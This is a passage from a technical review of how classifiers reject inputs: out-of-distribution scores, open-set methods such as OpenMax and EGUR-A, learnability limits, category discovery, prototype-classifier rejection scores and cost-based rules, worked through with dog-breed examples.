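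Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If the husky and Labrador classifier records weight in kilograms, the density is the same at 17.5 kg and 34.5 kg, so dogs of those weights are equally unusual. If it records the logarithm of weight instead, the density for the heavier dog is about twice that for the lighter one.

Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the ratio as the principled score. The ratio requires a model of the outliers, and the simplest model is the even spread in the reading by Boatas and colleagues. Density rejection is therefore sound as long as the outliers are spread roughly evenly.

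Real examples of outliers could supply a better model, but only if later outliers resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a large set of outliers. This improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by over 10%. A breed classifier trained this way could reject more malamutes but mislabel more dachshunds in snow.

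Balachandran, an independent researcher, responds to this argument in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) and calls the two sets of findings complementary. The paper compares detectors fitted only to known data with a linear classifier that had seen labelled outliers. The classifier reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and the detectors usually scored lower. The gap was 0.001 for photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training pictures, and mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 for outliers closer to the training data. For posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, it was 0.29. The limitation that Li and colleagues describe is therefore real, but its effect varies greatly and can be close to zero for obvious outliers.

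Balachandran also gives a mathematical reason for the gap. If the outliers differ from the known data only in their average, the AUROC of a single Gaussian fitted to the known data depends on the size of the shift in standard deviations, not on its direction. The detector therefore can't distinguish a shift caused by a new breed from an equally large one caused by odd lighting.

An outlier detector can appear to fail because the supposed outliers belong to a class in its training data. For this reason, one detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, well below chance. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

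Rozumnyi and colleagues show how much knowledge of the outliers can help. They used models that compare a picture with written names, and counted a picture as an outlier if it matched the name of some other class better than the name of any known class. When a language model generated the other names, about 20 close relatives of each known class, the best of these models, SigLIP2-g, missed 51.3% of the 655 mislabelled pictures. When the researchers supplied the correct names of all 522 new classes, it missed 6.0%. Its features were good enough to detect nearly all the pictures, but only with names that nobody would have in advance.

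## New classes: why one rejected input is not enough

Open-set recognition is the task of labelling inputs from the known classes while returning "unknown" for inputs from any other class. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the first formal definition. They measure how open a problem is by counting classes:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

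Training classes have examples in the training data, testing classes appear during use, and target classes are the ones the system has to recognise. The breed classifier has four training classes and the same four as targets. If it receives only those four breeds, its openness is 0. If it receives dogs of 28 breeds, its openness is 1 − √(8/32), or 50%.

An ordinary classifier makes errors in open problems because it also labels regions where it has no examples. Suppose the husky and Labrador classifier labels every dog from 26 to 100 kg "Labrador", although the training Labradors weighed between 24 and 36 kg. The labelled range spans 74 kg, of which 64 kg, or 86%, lies above the heaviest example. Scheirer and colleagues call this share the open space risk. An upper limit of 40 kg would reduce it to 4/14, or 29%. A limit of 36 kg would reduce it to zero, but the system would then reject any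 Labrador slightly heavier than those in the training data. They therefore define open-set recognition as minimising a weighted sum of open space risk and training error.

### What OpenMax adds

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) brought this idea to neural networks with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax and adds an output for "unknown". To set it up, developers average the raw scores of each class's correctly labelled training examples. The average for huskies might have a high score for husky, a middling one for Labrador and a low one for dachshund. For each class, developers then fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between the examples and their average. The distribution converts a new input's distance from the class average into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

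OpenMax uses these probabilities to move part of the raw scores of the top-ranked classes to "unknown". If w_k is the part that class k loses, the new scores are

class k: s_k × (1 − w_k)

unknown: s_1 × w_1 + ... + s_K × w_K

The softmax then runs over all K + 1 scores. Suppose a photograph has a raw score of 6 for husky and 0 for the other three breeds. An ordinary softmax would label it "husky" with a confidence of 0.99. If its pattern of scores is far from the husky average and husky loses 70% of its score, "unknown" gets 4.2 and husky keeps 1.8. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.88. If the photograph shows a malamute whose pattern is close to the husky average, husky might lose only 10% of its score. The probability of "husky" would then be 0.98, and the system would accept the label.

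The system rejects an input if "unknown" has the largest probability or if the largest probability is below a threshold. Bendale and Boult kept the threshold because some pictures of new classes have a pattern close to that of a known class but low scores overall.

A test of OpenMax used AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 80,000 pictures: 50,000 of known classes, 15,000 of classes missing from training and 15,000 "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but get a high confidence score. OpenMax handled 3,450 more pictures correctly than a confidence threshold on the softmax, and 9,847 more than AlexNet without a reject option.

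In this test, half of the pictures that OpenMax was supposed to reject were fooling images, which don't belong to any real class. "Unknown" counted as the right answer both for these and for pictures of real new classes. OpenMax also rejected some pictures of known classes. One was an ImageNet picture labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, that also showed a jeep. When Bendale and Boult cropped it into two parts, the system recognised both the agama and the jeep. Another was a picture of a hammerhead shark that had been altered to make AlexNet label it "scuba diver". OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead after a slight blur. A rejected picture may therefore need to be cropped, blurred or given a new label.

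Classifiers also often fail to reject inputs from new classes. Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an input from a new class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another kind of shark.

### New classes that resemble known ones

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study new-class inputs that get a confident label because they resemble a known class. Their main measure is how often the system accepts new-class inputs that have a confidence of at least 0.9.

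Better features can increase this share. In a classifier of aircraft types with a confidence threshold, replacing ResNet50, an older network, with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%. The share of new-class aircraft with confident predictions that it accepted rose from 48% to 87%. Both systems used default thresholds, so part of the increase may come from the DINOv2 system rejecting fewer aircraft of every kind.

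Their method, EGUR-A, takes the classifier's most likely class and checks whether the input has enough in common with that class's training examples. For a malamute that the classifier calls a husky, it makes four checks:

- Is the photograph about as close to the nearest training huskies as huskies usually are to each other?
- Is it clearly closer to them than to the examples of any other breed?
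- Are most of its nearest neighbours huskies?
- Is it clearly closer to the average husky than to the average of the next-best breed?

Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the weakest one sets the local risk:

local risk = 1 − min(strengths)

With strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, the local risk is 0.9. An average would have hidden the failed check. A separate residual risk measures how much of the input's features lies outside the directions in which the known training data mostly vary. EGUR-A combines the two:

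risk = a × local risk + (1 − a) × residual risk

The method accepts the label if the risk is below a threshold. The weight a and the threshold are set using only known-class data. The weight was 0.8 for birds, where the local checks were more useful, and 0.2 for a large set of ImageNet classes whose examples overlap heavily.

Chen and colleagues set each method's threshold so that all of them rejected the same share of known-class inputs. They used photographs of 200 bird species (the CUB dataset), a set of 100 aircraft types, and an ImageNet test with 500 known and 980 new classes. Half of the bird species and half of the aircraft types were new. ViM, the best of the other scores, also uses a residual.

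| Test set | Known-class inputs that each method rejected | Confident new-class inputs accepted: confidence threshold | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest confident new-class inputs on all three sets, but its rejection rates were very high. It accepted and correctly labelled only 27% of the aircraft from known types. Its advantage was also limited to confident mistakes. Across all confidence levels, a plain confidence threshold accepted fewer new-class birds than EGUR-A did, and ViM accepted fewer new-class aircraft and ImageNet pictures.

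EGUR-A sorts its rejections into two groups. "Unsupported-known-like" inputs look like a known class or get a confident label, but lack the evidence for that class. "Out-of-distribution-unknown" inputs don't resemble any known class. This separates a malamute from a picture of a brick wall, which a single "reject" label would not do. A plain threshold had accepted 388 aircraft and 281 birds from new classes, all with confident labels. EGUR-A put 375 of the aircraft and 189 of the birds in the "unsupported-known-like" group.

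These counts cover only new-class inputs, so they don't show how many known-class inputs end up in the same group, and EGUR-A rejected two in five known birds. A dog that looks partway between a Labrador and a retriever could easily fail the checks on neighbours and competing breeds, and an odd-looking husky could fail the check on distance. "Unsupported-known-like" therefore describes more precisely where an input lies, but it doesn't establish that the input belongs to a new class.

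### What known-class data cannot teach

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A can't separate new-class inputs from known ones if their features overlap completely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that overlap is a problem for every method that learns only from known-class data. They call outlier detection learnable for a given collection of situations if a single training procedure approaches the lowest possible error in every one of them as the amount of known-class data grows.

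An example shows why overlap prevents this. Suppose a system is trained only on huskies, and malamutes look exactly like the largest 20% of huskies. The system can either accept all dogs of that appearance or reject them all. If 5% of the dogs it receives are malamutes, accepting dogs of that appearance causes errors on 5% of all dogs and rejecting them causes errors on 19%, so it should accept them. If half are malamutes, accepting causes 50% errors and rejecting causes 10%, so it should reject them. The system cannot learn the share of malamutes from its training photographs of huskies, however many it has.

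Fang and colleagues express this as a condition on the lowest achievable error. If α is the share of outliers, learning requires

lowest error at α = (1 − α) × lowest error on known inputs + α × lowest error on outliers

In the example, the right-hand side is 0 for every α, because accepting everything makes no mistakes on huskies and rejecting everything makes none on malamutes. The left-hand side is 5% at α = 0.05 and 10% at α = 0.5, so the condition fails and detection isn't learnable.

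Even without overlap, detection can fail, because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples and a new class could lie in any of them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in some cases without overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to a weaker definition of learning, in which the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to another.

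They also prove that detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the known data from all outliers. For example, if every dog of a new breed differs by more than 3 kg from every possible husky and Labrador, the system can accept any dog within 3 kg of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a new breed, and it wrongly rejects fewer huskies and Labradors as the training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data often have helpful properties like this one.

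Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable when images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, so ranking inputs without choosing a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

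There may be no such gap between malamutes and huskies. The theorems also treat all outliers as one extra class, so even where perfect detection is possible, it only labels an input "unknown".

### A cascade that shows how far off an input is

Developers can avoid some of these limits by collecting examples of what lies outside the known classes. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a series of successively narrower filters. For a dog-breed classifier, the filters could check whether the input is an ordinary photograph, then whether it shows an animal, a mammal, a canine, a dog and a known breed. A page of handwritten digits would fail the first filter, a cat would fail at "canine", and a malamute should fail only at "known breed" if the classifier wasn't trained on that breed.

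They built such a cascade for MonuMAI, an app that recognises four architectural styles in photographs of monuments: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Users had also sent it pictures of other things, including ordinary buildings and monuments in other styles. The cascade has four layers:

1. An outlier detector removes inputs that don't look like ordinary colour photographs.
2. A classifier separates buildings from everything else.
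3. Another classifier separates monuments from ordinary buildings.
4. A version of MonuMAI's own style classifier rejects monuments if its probabilities are spread over several styles.

The two middle layers are ordinary classifiers trained on both positive and negative examples, including 50,000 pictures of buildings and 50,000 of other things. For the last layer, the researchers trained the style classifier to give low confidence to monuments from other parts of the world.

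The test set had 6,354 images, of which 1,038 showed one of the four known styles. Of the images that the cascade accepted, 88% were of a known style, compared with 41% for the original app, which rejected a picture only if it found no architectural elements. But the cascade accepted 76% of the known-style monuments, while the app accepted 90%.

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues argue that the layer at which an input fails gives the reason for its rejection. Each layer was right for 92% to 94% of the images in its own test, so the layer is a useful clue, but some of the reasons will be wrong. The monument filter rejected 5.8% of the known-style monuments as ordinary buildings, and the style filter rejected 18.8% of the known-style monuments in its test as "unknown style". Blurred, dark or tightly cropped pictures tend to fail at the building or monument filter. Because the cascade has no layer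 for blur, the app could reject a blurry photograph of a Gothic cathedral as "not a building" when the real reason is the blur.

The cascade also depends on how well its developers anticipate the inputs, because they have to name the steps from the outside world to the known classes and collect pictures for each one. But the pictures that fail at the last layer are mostly about the right subject, so they are a better place to look for new classes than an unsorted set of rejections. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that experts review these pictures and add new styles to the app.

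### How many rejections are of a new class?

Even a good rejector mostly returns inputs of other kinds if the new class is rare. Suppose 10,000 dogs arrive and 100 of them are malamutes. The rejector catches 80 malamutes and also rejects 5% of the 9,900 other dogs:

malamutes rejected: 0.80 × 100 = 80

other dogs rejected: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

share of malamutes among rejections: 80 / (80 + 495) = 14%

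A rejected dog is therefore a malamute about one time in seven. A malamute is 16 times as likely to be rejected as another dog, so a rejection raises the odds that the dog is a malamute from 1:99 to 16:99. But the initial odds were so low that a rejected dog is still probably not a malamute.

The share of rejections that are malamutes depends heavily on how common the new class is. With 1,000 malamutes among the 10,000 dogs, the same rejector would reject 800 malamutes and 450 other dogs, a share of 64%. With only 10 malamutes, the share would be below 2%. To make half of the rejections malamutes in the original example, the developers would have to lower the false rejection rate from 5% to 0.8% without missing any more malamutes.

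Published detection rates can therefore mislead anyone who wants to find new classes. In the bird test, EGUR-A rejected 88% of the new-class birds and 41% of the known ones. If 1% of incoming birds were of a new species, only about 2% of the birds it rejected would be new. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common the outliers are. A conformal test can hold the false rejection rate at a chosen level, such as 5%, but this doesn't remove the problem.

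### From a pool of rejections to a new class

To find a new class, developers can collect the rejected inputs, look for groups among them, ask people to label some members of each group, and retrain the system. Bendale and Boult proposed using OpenMax in a similar way, with people labeling the rejected inputs and the system learning the new categories step by step.

Collecting enough inputs can take a while. If 1% of dogs are malamutes and the rejector rejects 80% of them, it has to process about 1,250 dogs to collect ten malamutes. By then it will also have rejected about 62 other dogs.

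Grouping the rejections helps because members of a new class tend to resemble each other, while many other rejections have little in common. Suppose the 575 rejections include a tight group of 80 dogs, 70 of which are malamutes. Malamutes then make up 88% of the group but only 14% of the whole pool. Somebody who labels ten random dogs from the group can expect to find about nine malamutes, compared with one or two if the ten came from the whole pool.

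But a group of similar rejected inputs doesn't have to be a new class. Photographs of dachshunds in snow would also form a group, and so would photographs taken through the same dirty lens or 80 pictures of one strange-looking Labrador. The inputs in a group have something in common, and a person has to find out what it is.

Hendrickx and colleagues suggest combining rejection with active learning, in which a system selects examples for a person to label. Labels for novelty rejections could reveal new kinds of data, and labels for ambiguity rejections could improve the boundary between known classes. But active learning normally avoids outliers, because their labels don't improve the model. Grouping the rejections before asking for labels helps to avoid labeling isolated outliers.

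Some classifiers can add the new class without full retraining. If a classifier compares each input with the average of every class, developers can add an average for malamutes. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, they can store the rejected malamutes as examples. Either way, the examples omit the 20 malamutes that the rejector missed, which are probably the ones that look most like huskies. A classifier that learns the new class from the other 80 may still label such dogs "husky".

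### How well can systems discover classes?

Researchers study the grouping step under the name category discovery. In novel category discovery, all the unlabelled inputs belong to new classes, while in generalized category discovery they come from both known and new classes, which is closer to a pool of rejections. The system uses what it learned from the labelled classes to divide the unlabelled inputs into groups. The new groups have no names, so testers match them to the true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

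*CoGe-GCD* (2026) reports results for the harder case where the system isn't told how many classes there are. The table compares its method with agglomerative clustering, which starts with single images and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The figures are the percentages of images put in the right class.

| Data set | Known classes: simple clustering | Known classes: CoGe-GCD | New classes: simple clustering | New classes: CoGe-GCD |
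|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 77.8 | 93.9 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.6 | 84.3 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Birds (CUB) | 33.3 | 69.6 | 36.9 | 60.7 |
| Aircraft | 10.3 | 59.3 | 16.0 | 50.0 |
| Cars | 10.6 | 69.9 | 10.9 | 40.6 |

Simple clustering finds most new classes when the categories are broad, but it almost completely fails on car models, and the newer method still puts about three in five new-class cars in the wrong group. When classes are similar, a rejector often misses inputs from the new ones, and the inputs it does catch are hard to group.

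These tests are easier than searching through real rejections. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) describes the usual set-up for the birds, with 1,500 labelled pictures of 100 species and 4,500 unlabelled pictures of all 200. If the species are about equally common, roughly two thirds of the unlabelled pictures show new species. In the malamute example, the new class made up 1% of the pictures before rejection and 14% after. Every unlabelled bird picture also belongs to one of the 200 species, so the system never has to set aside a blurred picture or one with a thumb over the lens.

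Accuracy is lower when new classes keep arriving. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tested this on birds over five rounds. Its method placed 44.4% of new-class birds correctly in the first round and 39.4% in the fifth, while its accuracy on earlier classes fell from 87.3% to 78.3%. In the fifth round, an older method, MetaGCD, was more accurate on new classes (46.4%) but much less accurate on earlier ones (50.0%). A system that adds malamutes could therefore become worse at recognising huskies, so its developers have to test the old breeds again after each update.

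Speed also matters if a system has to discover classes during use. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* describes a method, PACT, that processes inputs as they arrive.

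## How a single score hides the reason

A dog between two breeds, an outlier and a dog of a new breed can all score below the same threshold. This is easy to see in prototype classifiers, because their scores depend on only a few distances. A prototype classifier represents each class by one or more typical points, called prototypes, and gives an input the label of the nearest one. The usual training method, learning vector quantization, moves the prototypes to reduce labelling errors.

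### Two dogs with the same score

A common measure of certainty for these classifiers is the relative similarity:

relative similarity = (d2 − d1) / (d2 + d1)

Here d1 is the squared distance from the input to the nearest prototype, and d2 is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. The score is close to 1 for an input right next to a prototype and 0 for an input equally far from both classes. The system rejects inputs whose score is below a threshold.

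Suppose two measurements describe each dog, with the husky prototype at (−1, 0) and the Labrador prototype at (1, 0). All three dogs in the table are closer to the husky prototype.

| | Clear husky | In-between dog | Distant dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.05, 0.31) | (−5, 9.17) |
| d1 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 |
| d2 | 4.25 | 1.2 | 120 |
| Relative similarity | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Boundary distance | 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

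The distant dog's d1 and d2 are both 100 times those of the in-between dog. The factor cancels out, so 0.2/2.2 and 20/220 give the same score, about 0.09, and no threshold can accept one of these dogs and reject the other. The in-between dog calls for ambiguity rejection and the distant dog for novelty rejection, but somebody who sees only the score can't tell which dog it belongs to.

For these two prototypes, the score of a dog at (x, y) simplifies to

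relative similarity = 2|x| / (1 + x² + y²)

The score is low near the boundary between the breeds, where x is close to 0, and far from both prototypes, where x² + y² is large. In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (2022), Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues describe the same two cases and compute counterfactual explanations for rejections based on this and similar scores. In *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces* (2016), Fischer considers it an advantage that a single score that takes little compute rejects both kinds of input, which is true if the only aim is to avoid wrong labels.

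The boundary distance in the last row of the table is another common score:

boundary distance = |d1 − d2| / (2 × squared distance between the two prototypes)

In this example, the score equals the distance to the line x = 0 divided by the gap between the prototypes. The distant dog is 5 units from the line and the gap is 2, so its score is 2.5. This is five times the clear husky's score, and the system would confidently label the distant dog "husky". Hein and colleagues' theorem describes a similar effect in ReLU networks.

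With an upper limit as well, a single score can be enough to identify the reason for a rejection if ambiguity and novelty move the score in opposite directions. Hendrickx and colleagues note that for a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, a very small distance to the boundary suggests ambiguity and an unusually large one suggests novelty. With limits of 0.1 and 1, the system would accept the clear husky, reject the in-between dog as ambiguous and reject the distant dog as novel.

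But this works only for outliers far from the boundary. A dog at (−1, 50) has a boundary distance of 0.5, the same as the clear husky, although its d1 is 2,500. A dog at (0, 50) has a score of 0, so the system would label it ambiguous without any sign that it is also an outlier.

Using d1 alone has the opposite weakness. It identifies all the distant dogs, but the in-between dog, with a d1 of 1, may look ordinary. In Fischer's overview of these scores, relative similarity detects both ambiguity and outliers, boundary distance and class probabilities detect only ambiguity, and distance to the nearest prototype detects only outliers.

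### What each design can detect

The same limits apply to other classifiers. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three types of rejector. A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier, a dependent rejector uses the classifier's output, such as its confidence, and an integrated rejector forms a single model with the classifier.

A separated filter trained on ordinary huskies and Labradors would reject the distant dog and let the in-between dog through, so its rejections are easy to interpret. Developers can also add the filter to an existing classifier, and it saves computation because the classifier never processes rejected inputs.

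A separated rejector can also learn to catch ambiguous inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a system by Asif and Minhas that trains a classifier and a rejector together, penalising wrong labels and incorrect rejections. In use, the rejector works alone and recognises inputs similar to those the classifier mislabelled in training. Its rejections are harder to interpret because it has learned where the errors occur but not what caused them.

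Dependent rejectors can also extend an existing classifier, and they are better suited to detecting ambiguity because they can use its scores. The causes they can detect depend on the classifier. Discriminative models, such as decision trees, logistic regression and standard neural networks, learn only how to tell the classes apart, by estimating p(y | x), the probability of each class y for a given input x.

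Class probabilities from a decision tree, for example, support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. In the earlier example, where huskies weigh about 22 kg and Labradors about 30 kg, a tree might make a single split at 26 kg. About 97.7% of the training dogs above 26 kg are Labradors, so the tree gives every dog above that weight a probability of 0.977 for Labrador, whether it weighs 30 kg, 42 kg or 420 kg. A lower probability, such as 0.6, would show that the breeds overlap in that weight range, but no probability would show that a weight is unusual.

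A model of the data density p(x) has the reverse problem: it rejects the 42 kg dog but accepts the ambiguous 26 kg dog.

A generative model of inputs and classes together, p(x, y), supplies both quantities:

p(x) = p(x, husky) + p(x, Labrador)

p(husky | x) = p(x, husky) / p(x)

The two weight curves in the earlier example form such a model, so the system could give the 26 kg dog and the 42 kg dog different types of rejection.

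Hendrickx and colleagues explain why developers don't always choose a generative model. Density is hard to estimate when there are many features, and the model has to fit the whole range of inputs, although only the area near the boundary between classes matters for choosing a label. Fischer compared a mixture of Gaussians, which is a generative model, with a discriminative prototype classifier on four data sets. The discriminative classifier was at least as accurate on all four, with or without rejection, even though the mixture had more adjustable parameters.

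The survey concludes that a discriminative model can't be used for novelty rejection. This is right for the model's class probabilities but too strong for the other information inside it. A prototype classifier learns only to separate classes, yet d1 still reveals the distant dog, and the features of neural networks can reveal obvious outliers. But this information is a by-product of training and can be poor. As Fischer points out, prototypes placed to separate classes may not represent the data well, so a large d1 can also mean that the prototype is poorly placed.

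Integrated rejectors vary the most in the kinds of input they reject. One version of the support vector machine draws two boundaries and rejects inputs that fall between them, so it rejects only ambiguous inputs. Another approach learns a separate region for each class, so an input inside two regions counts as ambiguous and one outside all of them counts as novel.

For the dogs in the table, the regions could be circles around the prototypes that include every point within a squared distance of 1.5. The clear husky is inside one circle, the in-between dog is inside both, and the distant dog is inside neither. The system can report the right reason in each case because it keeps one result per class. But the reasons depend on the size of the circles. If the limit were 0.9, the in-between dog would be outside both circles and the system would report it as novel.

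### The learned "reject" class

An integrated rejector can also be a classifier with "reject" as an extra class. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this for novelty rejection. Developers who can simulate representative outliers add them to the training data under a separate label. A high score for that class then means that the input resembles the simulated outliers.

The meaning becomes less clear if the examples are mixed. Suppose the developers collect photographs that the breed classifier should have rejected, including dogs between two breeds, cats and blurred pictures, and label them all "reject". For inputs like these, a well-trained classifier's output for the extra class estimates a sum:

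p(reject | x) = p(between breeds | x) + p(cat | x) + p(blurred | x)

A cat might contribute 0 + 0.9 + 0 and an ambiguous dog 0.9 + 0 + 0. Both get 0.9, and you can't recover the three parts from the total. The network may well have internal features that separate cats from ambiguous dogs, since it has to recognise both. But training only checks whether the total is right, so it doesn't require the network to keep the groups apart.

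The developers could keep the reason for each rejection by using three extra classes instead of one. They would then need to label every rejected training example with a reason, and the classes would cover only the causes they thought of. The classifier might still label a photograph of a malamute "husky", or put it in whichever extra class it resembles most.

Other systems learn to reject without any examples labelled "reject". Their training objective, which Fischer compares to Chow's, includes a penalty for each rejection, so the model learns to reject when the expected penalty for giving a label is higher. Training the classifier and the rejector together can improve accuracy, because the classifier doesn't have to fit examples that the system will reject.

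With this objective, the classifier learns to use "reject" for every source of error in the training data. Class overlap, mislabelled examples and too simple a model all have the same effect on training, because each makes a label more likely to be wrong. The objective also doesn't determine what the system does with a cat if the training set contains no cats. One remedy is to build a separate model for each cause. Fischer mentions two prototype classifiers by Villmann and colleagues that include rejection costs in training, one for ambiguity and the other for outliers.

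### How the scores compare in tests

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014), in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, tested these scores on three kinds of prototype classifier, each with one prototype per class. They used five data sets:

- two overlapping artificial clusters with added noise
- 2,310 small patches of outdoor photographs in seven classes
- 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, taken from different angles
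- 215 meat samples with a high or low fat content
- 306 patients, classed by whether they survived for more than five years after breast cancer surgery

For each score, they raised the threshold step by step and measured the accuracy on the inputs that the system still labelled. Relative similarity and boundary distance usually gave similar results. On the artificial clusters, where the true probabilities are known, both came close to Chow's rule with some classifiers.

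The distance to the nearest prototype did poorly on all five data sets. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous inputs, so this result doesn't show how useful the distance would be with many outliers. Combining this distance with the boundary distance, with a separate threshold for each, gave the best results in nearly all cases. It also lets a system record which threshold an input failed. But finding the best pair of thresholds took an exhaustive search, so Fischer and colleagues recommend relative similarity together with a classifier that learns how to weight the features.

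That recommendation is based entirely on accuracy. The tests didn't check whether a rejected input was ambiguous or an outlier, so mixing the two didn't hurt relative similarity's results.

Mixing the reasons for rejection in one score can reduce accuracy when a system rejects many inputs. On the artificial clusters, Fischer found that relative similarity matched the best possible rule until about 25% of the inputs had been rejected. Its accuracy then dropped because it increasingly rejected correctly labelled inputs that it confused with outliers. The formula for the two dog prototypes shows why, since it gives dogs at (−4, 0) and (−0.25, 0) the same score of 0.47. The first is on the far side of the husky prototype from the Labradors and is probably an unusual husky, while the second is close to the boundary.

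### Thresholds for separate regions

The same score can also mean different things for different classes. In a later study, Fischer and colleagues created five clusters in a row, with standard deviations ranging from 0.5 to 20. A relative similarity threshold high enough for the most compact cluster would reject most points in the widest one. They therefore gave each prototype's region its own threshold, called a local threshold.

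Choosing these thresholds one region at a time doesn't give the best result. In an example with three regions, rejecting one correct label in each region catches 9 errors, while rejecting three in the third region and none elsewhere catches 25. Fischer and colleagues developed an exact method for finding the best combination and a much faster approximation that performed almost as well.

Local thresholds helped simple classifiers most. On the photographs of objects, a single threshold often made the weakest classifier reject more correct labels than necessary, and local thresholds clearly improved its accuracy. Classifiers that learn a separate distance measure for each prototype gained little, because they already adjust to differences between regions. One of these labelled about 95% of the outdoor patches correctly, and rejecting 10% of the patches raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage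 points. On the meat samples, rejecting 10% raised a simpler classifier's accuracy from about 92% to 94%, and local thresholds did slightly better than a single one.

Fischer and colleagues also tested medical data from 147 patients, 102 with benign adrenal tumours and 45 with malignant ones. The classifier used 32 steroid measurements from urine samples. Local thresholds and a single threshold performed almost equally well up to a rejection rate of 10%, and local thresholds were better above that.

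Local thresholds can improve the choice of which inputs to reject, but they don't show why an input was rejected. The in-between dog and the distant dog have the same nearest prototype and the same score, so a separate threshold for the husky region would still accept both or reject both.

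## Rules that use a confidence score and an outlier score

A system can treat the in-between dog and the distant dog differently by estimating both how likely the classifier's label is to be wrong and how likely the input is to be an outlier. How much weight each estimate gets depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

### The cost-based rule

Suppose that for each input we have the probability r that the label would be wrong if the input is of a known class, and the probability q that the input is an outlier. Here, an outlier is any input from outside the known data, so malamutes are outliers even when they look like huskies.

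As in Chow's rule, a correct label costs nothing and a wrong label for a known-class input costs 1. Rejecting a known-class input costs c, labelling an outlier costs k, and rejecting an outlier costs nothing. The average costs are then

label: (1 − q) × r + q × k

reject: (1 − q) × c

The system should reject the input if labelling it costs more. Dividing both costs by 1 − q gives the rule:

reject the input if r + k × q / (1 − q) > c

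The fraction q / (1 − q) is the odds that the input is an outlier. If q is 0, only Chow's rule remains.

With c = 0.3 and k = 1, the system rejects all three of these dogs:

| Dog | r | q | Outlier term | Total | Cost of labelling | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between Labrador and retriever | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Looks like a husky, may be a malamute | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
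| Probably a Labrador, unusual photograph | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The first dog's total comes almost entirely from r, so this is an ambiguity rejection. The second dog's total comes mostly from the outlier term, so this is a novelty rejection. For the third dog, neither term reaches 0.3 alone, but their sum does.

A system with a separate threshold of 0.3 for each term would label the third dog. That mistake adds only 0.01 to the average loss, but others would add more. For example, the system would also label a dog with 0.29 in each term, whose total of 0.58 is nearly twice the limit.

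The result also depends on k. The derivation assumes that every label for an outlier is equally bad. This is true of a malamute, but a dachshund in snow has a correct label on the list. If the classifier labelled half of all outliers correctly, the average loss from labelling one might fall from 1 to 0.5. The third dog's total would then be 0.26, and the system should label it.

### Why the two terms add up

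Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that no rule has a lower average cost than this one. They write the odds as

q / (1 − q) = π / (1 − π) × p(x | outlier) / p(x | known)

where π is the share of outliers among all inputs. The second fraction is the density ratio that Zhang and Wischik defend as the principled outlier score.

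Costs are often hard to specify, so Franc and colleagues also studied systems that must meet set limits. A developer might require the system to accept at least 70% of known-class inputs and at most 20% of outliers, with as few wrong labels as possible. The best rule again adds r to a multiple of the density ratio, and only the multiple and the threshold change.

They illustrate this with artificial data in which each input is a single number. Three known classes are centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the outliers cluster tightly around 3, in the middle of a known class. No threshold on confidence alone met the two limits, because the classifier is fairly confident around 3. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known-class inputs, and the best sum of confidence and the ratio lowered this to 13.3%. The ratio and the sum had the same AUROC for detecting outliers,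 0.88, so AUROC doesn't reflect the improvement.

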